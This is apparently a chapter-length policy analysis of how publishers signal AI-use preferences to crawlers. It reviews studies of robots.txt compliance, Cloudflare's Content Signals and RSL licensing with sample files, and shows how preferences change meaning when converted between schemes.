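Robots.txt bans on AI crawlers multiplied long before the shared opt-out token. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supplied three widely used training datasets. Within a year, robots.txt rules came to fully restrict more than 5% of the text tokens in one dataset, C4, and more than 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. Sites often treated AI developers very differently from one another, and their robots.txt files often did not match their terms. A shared opt-out token should reduce the uneven treatment of developers, but it does not fix the mismatch with terms of service.

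That study counted refusals but did not test whether crawlers respected them. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers, found that the share of AI crawler requests going to pages that robots.txt had closed to them rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit's customers are not a random sample of websites, and the company gains if publishers conclude that robots.txt is not enough. Part of the rise may also come from user-request crawlers like ChatGPT-User, which their operators do not consider bound by the file.

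*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), a controlled study by Kim, Bock and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion without relying on a vendor. The researchers changed the robots.txt instructions on their own institution's websites and followed 130 self-declared bots in the server logs for 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. The study covered one institution, so the rates for individual bots may not hold elsewhere, but the researchers could compare behaviour before and after each change.

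All such counts depend on crawlers identifying themselves accurately. In August 2025 Cloudflare set up new websites that nobody had linked to, banned all crawlers from them and asked Perplexity's AI search service about their content. The service gave detailed answers. Cloudflare concluded that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, the service fetched pages with a program that presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed this, arguing that Cloudflare had confused requests on behalf of users with crawling. In the same test, ChatGPT read the robots.txt file and stopped there.

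In figures from November 2026, ScalePost, a firm that tracks how AI systems use websites, counted about 1 billion requests in 30 days from the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI across more than 50 publisher properties. Abu-Fadel reports that 0.15% of these requests were for robots.txt, which amounts to about 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 a day for each property. The standard advises crawlers not to rely on a copy of the file for more than 24 hours, so one request a day from each crawler would normally be enough for each web server. The low percentage is therefore not evidence that the companies skip the file, and it does not show whether they followed its rules.

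None of these methods will work for the shared token, since a company that honours it may still fetch every page.

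## Content Signals and Really Simple Licensing

Some publishers already use schemes designed outside the IETF and the AI companies. In September 2025, Cloudflare gave its customers a robots.txt line that names permitted purposes. In December, a group of publishers and technology companies released version 1.0 of Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a format that can attach a price to each purpose.

### Content Signals

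The vocabulary of Cloudflare (2025) has three purposes:

| Signal | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `search` | Building a search index and returning links and short excerpts, but no AI-generated summaries |
| `ai-input` | Feeding content into an AI model, for example for grounding or AI search answers |
| `ai-train` | Training or fine-tuning AI models |

The publisher answers yes or no in an ordinary robots.txt group:

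```
User-Agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

Leaving a signal out neither grants nor restricts permission. The definitions are in comments above the group, which crawler software skips. The comments also include the legal claim that any restriction in the signals is an express reservation of rights under Article 4 of the EU copyright directive.

By then, more than 3.8 million domains had turned on Cloudflare's managed robots.txt, a file the company writes for customers who want to refuse AI training. Cloudflare added the line above to all of these files. The customers had chosen only to refuse training, and Cloudflare added the permission for search itself. It left out `ai-input` because it did not want to guess their preference. Free customers without a robots.txt file received the comments but no signals, so their files do not reserve any rights.

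IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal* lists 21 of 502 news publishers as using the signal. All 21 allow search and refuse training, and 17 leave `ai-input` blank, as in Cloudflare's default. The other four set a value for `ai-input`, which cannot have come from the default. The Atlantic and Norway's Dagbladet refuse AI input, and Sweden's SVT Nyheter and the Dutch Nederlands Dagblad allow it.

The definition of `ai-train` covers every kind of AI model, whereas the IETF draft covers only generative models. A literal reading of the default line would forbid a search engine from training its ranking model on a page it may list. Cloudflare's text has no rule for this overlap. In *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals*, Tremante and Romm (October 2025) proposed the three purposes to the IETF group and suggested that the group's own definition of search could replace Cloudflare's. Under that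 definition, a preference about search applied regardless of the other preferences.

#### A fourth field

In July 2026 Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced an optional field, `use`, for what a crawler may keep and reshare:

- `use=immediate`: the crawler may act on the page but must not keep or reuse any of it
- `use=reference`: it may index the page and show excerpts, with a link to the source
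- `use=full`: it may write summaries of the page or republish its text

Cloudflare added `use=reference`, which does not permit summaries, to its managed files. The company thus now answers for its customers much of the question it declined to guess at in 2025. The managed file reproduced in Cloudflare's *robots.txt setting* does not define the new field. A version on the help site of the software company Panic has an extra comment that lists the field's three values but does not explain them.

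Cloudflare also uses "search" in two senses. In the crawler-blocking controls that Lee and Becker describe, Search means collecting or indexing content to answer questions about it later. That would include an AI answer engine's crawler, although the `search` signal excludes AI summaries. A customer who allows search in both places therefore gives two different permissions.

### What crawler operators do with the line

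Search Engine Roundtable quotes John Mueller of Google, who knew of no crawler or language model that used the Content Signals line and wrote that it had "no effects whatsoever". This could matter in court, because the Amsterdam judges in the HowardsHome case asked whether automated systems could detect and process a reservation in practice. A line that no crawler reads would do badly on that test. It might do better in Hamburg, because `ai-train=no` takes little interpretation. In its press release, Cloudflare (2025) claims only that robots.txt preferences "can have legal significance".

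Cloudflare can also act on its own, because it stands between crawlers and its customers' servers. According to Lee and Becker, a bot that abuses the signals will lose its "Verified" status and its access to sites. This would be a serious penalty, since Cloudflare serves more than 20% of web domains. The company also proposes that bot operators state their intended use in a header with each request. As with P3P, the party that wants the data would describe its own purpose, but a false description would carry a penalty. Cloudflare can detect a service that republishes whole articles much more easily than one that trains on them in private.

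Cloudflare dropped its strongest threat, a plan to block every crawler that combines training with search, including Googlebot, Bingbot and Apple's Applebot, for customers who blocked training. The blocks were due to start on 15 September 2026. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a robots.txt rule will replace them. The rule affects the 17% of Cloudflare sites that block AI training, while fewer than 1% refuse search.

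Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the new arrangement as a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft, and introduces an "Accountable" label for crawlers with mixed uses. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple honour training opt-outs, but that Bing's support for the robots.txt rule was still pending.

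The managed file therefore supplements Content Signals by banning eight names that AI companies recognise, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Google-Extended. Google-Extended also controls grounding in the Gemini app, so a customer who leaves `ai-input` blank still refuses one kind of AI input at Google.

### Really Simple Licensing

With RSL, a publisher writes its terms in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information with tags, and adds a line to robots.txt that gives the file's address. The licence can also travel inside a photograph or an e-book. This file offers a newspaper's archive for AI answers at 1.5 cents per page fetched:

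```
<rsl xmlns="https://rslstandard.org/rsl">
  <content url="/archive/">
    <license>
      <permits type="usage">ai-input</permits>
      <payment type="crawl">
        <amount currency="USD">0.015</amount>
      </payment>
    </license>
  </content>
</rsl>
```

The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) adopts Cloudflare's three purposes and adds three more. `ai-index` means inclusion in an AI system's internal index, `ai-all` means any use by AI systems, and `all` means any automated processing. `ai-all` includes AI uses that nobody has listed yet, so it is the kind of catch-all that the IETF group removed.

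A licence can also be limited to certain countries or kinds of user, such as educational or government users. The kind of user depends on who is responsible for the automated use, not on who benefits from the result, so a student's question to a commercial chatbot is a commercial use. The definition of non-commercial use is just "Non-commercial purposes", which leaves open the disputes that Creative Commons has faced over the term.

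#### Tying a purpose to a price

The payment types differ in what triggers them and in who can count it:

| Payment type | What the licensee owes | Who can count it |
|---|---|---|
| `purchase`, `subscription` | One payment, or regular payments | Both sides |
| `crawl` | A fee each time it fetches the content | The publisher, from its server log |
| `training` | A fee each time it trains on the content | Only the AI company |
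| `use` | A fee each time the content contributes to an AI output | Only the AI company |
| `attribution` | Visible credit and a working link | Anyone who sees the output, if they know the source |
| `contribution` | A good-faith contribution in money or kind | Nobody precisely |
| `free` | Nothing | No count needed |

At 1.5 cents a page, one pass over an archive of 100,000 articles costs $1,500, whether the company then uses the articles in one answer or a million. A fee per use reflects the articles' value more closely, but the newspaper has to trust the company's count. RSL therefore lets a publisher require reports, for example each time a system uses an article for grounding or cites it. A company that cannot supply the reports must treat the use as unlicensed.

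One of the ready-made licences from the RSL Collective, the non-profit that maintains the format, permits both training and AI input in return for a link whenever an AI application uses the content to generate a result. A company can meet that condition for retrieved articles but can hardly do so for training data, and the same is true of the credit that Creative Commons asks for.

RSL is stricter than the other schemes when information is missing or invalid. Once a publisher lists permitted uses, every use missing from the list is refused. If a company cannot obtain a valid licence file, it must treat the content as unlicensed, whereas a spelling mistake in the IETF format cancels a refusal. The RSL specification's examples do not always follow its rule on lists. One describes the site as open to ordinary search, but its licence permits only `ai-all`, in return for a negotiated royalty,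 and so, read literally, refuses search.

### From a preference to an agreement

A preference expresses what the newspaper would like, while a licence contains terms the AI company has accepted. An RSL file can name a licence server, in which case the company's software must request a token (a digital proof of permission) from that server before fetching the article, even if the licence is free. Both sides then have a record of who accepted which terms.

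If the terms require a link and the company leaves it out, the newspaper can argue that the company broke a promise, without having to show that copyright law forbids a summary without a link. The promise could hold even in a country where the company needed no permission under copyright law. RSL also lets a publisher warrant that it owns the rights and that it has any consent required for personal data. A newspaper would be rash to give the second warranty for an archive full of people like the shopkeeper.

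Cloudflare's comments begin with the words "As a condition of accessing this website" and claim that anyone who accesses the site agrees to the signals, yet Cloudflare's announcement calls the signals preferences that some companies might ignore. It is hard to show that a company accepted terms in comments its software skips, though the argument is stronger against a company that knew about them. Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*, reports that publishers testing a similar approach have added search-only contracts to their website terms and plan to sue AI companies that do not pay their bills.

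RSL has the same limit, because its rules bind only the companies that adopt it. A company that never requests a token has agreed to nothing, so the newspaper still depends on copyright, a reservation of rights or a block. A licence is therefore more useful to a publisher who wants to allow use on certain conditions than to one who wants to refuse it, since a company that is refused has no agreement to sign.

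### Who supports it and who pays

In January 2026 the RSL Collective told a House of Lords committee that more than 1,500 organisations supported the format. Its publication *The RSL 1.0 Standard* lists supporters including the Associated Press, The Guardian, Reddit, Cloudflare and Creative Commons. It does not list any of the four companies behind the shared training opt-out.

In November 2026, the collective became the Internet Licensing Collective, with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and platforms, and gained its first paying customer, Yahoo. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Yahoo will pay for content used in answers from Scout, its AI search tool. Yahoo pays one blanket fee, linked to revenue, for access to the collective's content, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content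 licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026). Neither side has disclosed the amount.

Purpose also affects how the collective divides the money. According to an excerpt in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026), payments depend on whether the system uses an article for grounding, retrieval or display, and on whether it credits the publisher. Using an article only to check a fact may earn the publisher less. Such a check leaves no visible mark on the answer, so the split depends on Yahoo's records.

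Yahoo helped to write RSL, and one of its employees is an editor of the specification, so its deal is weak evidence that other AI companies will follow. The deal also covers only answers, not training. Guaglione cites an estimate by Mather Economics, a consultancy, that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. The estimate uses the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had taken a licence from the collective when Yahoo signed. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google has been expanding its own programme.

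### One wish, written ten ways

Suppose the newspaper wants four things:

- Search engines may list its articles.
- Software may translate them for readers who need an accessible version.
- AI systems may summarize them, but only with a link.
- Nobody may use them for training or fine-tuning.

RSL comes closest. The newspaper can write two licences in one file, one free and one that requires attribution:

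```
<rsl xmlns="https://rslstandard.org/rsl">
  <content url="/">
    <license>
      <permits type="usage">search</permits>
      <prohibits type="usage">ai-train</prohibits>
    </license>
    <license>
      <permits type="usage">ai-input ai-index</permits>
      <payment type="attribution"/>
    </license>
  </content>
</rsl>
```

For each scheme that can express any part of the wish, the table shows the closest version. The P3P codes, the advertising consent string and the genomic codes have no suitable terms.

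| Scheme | What the newspaper sets | Search | Translation | Summary only with a link | Training and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSL | The file above | Allowed | Allowed as AI input, so it also needs a link | **Expressed** | Refused for all AI models |
| Content Signals | `search=yes, ai-input=yes, ai-train=no` | Allowed | Allowed as AI input | Allowed, link not required | Refused for all AI models |
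| IETF draft 08 | `train-ai=n, ai-use=y, search=y` | Allowed, with training of search-only models | Titles and excerpts under Search, full articles under AI Use | Allowed, link not required | Refused for generative models |
| Shared training opt-out | `User-Agent: __usage_ai-training` with `Disallow: /` | No term | No term | No term, but Google also stops grounding in the Gemini app | Refused for generative models |
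| OpenAI's crawler names | Ban GPTBot, allow OAI-SearchBot | Allowed in ChatGPT | No term | Allowed, link not required | Refused at OpenAI |
| Google's controls | Ban Google-Extended, stay in AI Overviews | Allowed | No term | Allowed in Search, refused in the Gemini app | Refused for future Gemini models, perhaps not for Search's own fine-tuning |
| Microsoft's controls | Refuse training, allow grounding | Unaffected | No term | Allowed in Copilot, link not required | Refused at Microsoft |
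| TDM Reservation Protocol | `tdm-reservation: 1` | Perhaps refused | Unclear | Only in the linked policy | Refused, except for research |
| CC signals (draft) | Credit, applied to AI use | No need for a signal | Allowed with credit | Nearly: credit that should include a link | Cannot refuse |
| Creative Commons BY licence | Link to the licence | Allowed | Allowed with credit | Credit, if the summary needs permission | Cannot refuse |

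No scheme has a term for accessibility. A publisher who refuses AI input to prevent summaries therefore also refuses a tool that translates the whole article for a reader, unless an exception applies, such as the IETF's exception for material the user provides. RSL's user categories do not help, because they describe the tool's operator and not the reader.

Cloudflare's `use` field has no value that allows a summary and requires a link. `use=reference` includes the link but allows only excerpts, and `use=full` allows a summary but does not require a link.

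### What gets lost between schemes

The labels look so similar that a company might write software to convert one scheme into another, but some conversions would change what the newspaper said.

Content Signals cannot express conditions such as the link that RSL requires. If the software writes `ai-input=yes`, it permits summaries without a link, and if it writes `ai-input=no`, it disallows the summaries and translations that the newspaper wanted. A price is lost in the same way, because a newspaper that asks for 1.5 cents is giving neither an unconditional yes nor a no.

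**Similar terms differ in scope between the two formats.** The default that Cloudflare added to 3.8 million domains refuses the training of any AI model. The IETF line that looks equivalent, `search=y, train-ai=n`, lets a search engine train its ranking models and puts no limit on training a spam filter. Converting Cloudflare's line to the IETF format would therefore loosen the refusal on all those sites without any owner changing a setting.

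RSL and the IETF format treat unlisted uses differently. An RSL licence that permits only `ai-input` also prohibits search and training, because it does not list them. Software that converts this licence to the IETF format by copying only the stated value produces `ai-use=y` and leaves search and training unknown. In the EU, a company could treat the lack of a stated training preference as permission to train.

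Converting the newspaper's wish to the TDM Reservation Protocol reduces it to a 1. Anyone who converts the 1 back into Content Signals cannot tell that the newspaper welcomed search unless they also read the linked policy.

A publisher can use several schemes at once, but no common rule determines which one prevails when they conflict. If a newspaper writes `ai-input=yes` in robots.txt but requires a link in its RSL file, a company can cite the `yes` to justify using its articles without a link. The newspaper is better off leaving AI input blank in every yes-or-no scheme and stating the condition only in the RSL file, although companies that don't read RSL will then find no stated preference about summaries.
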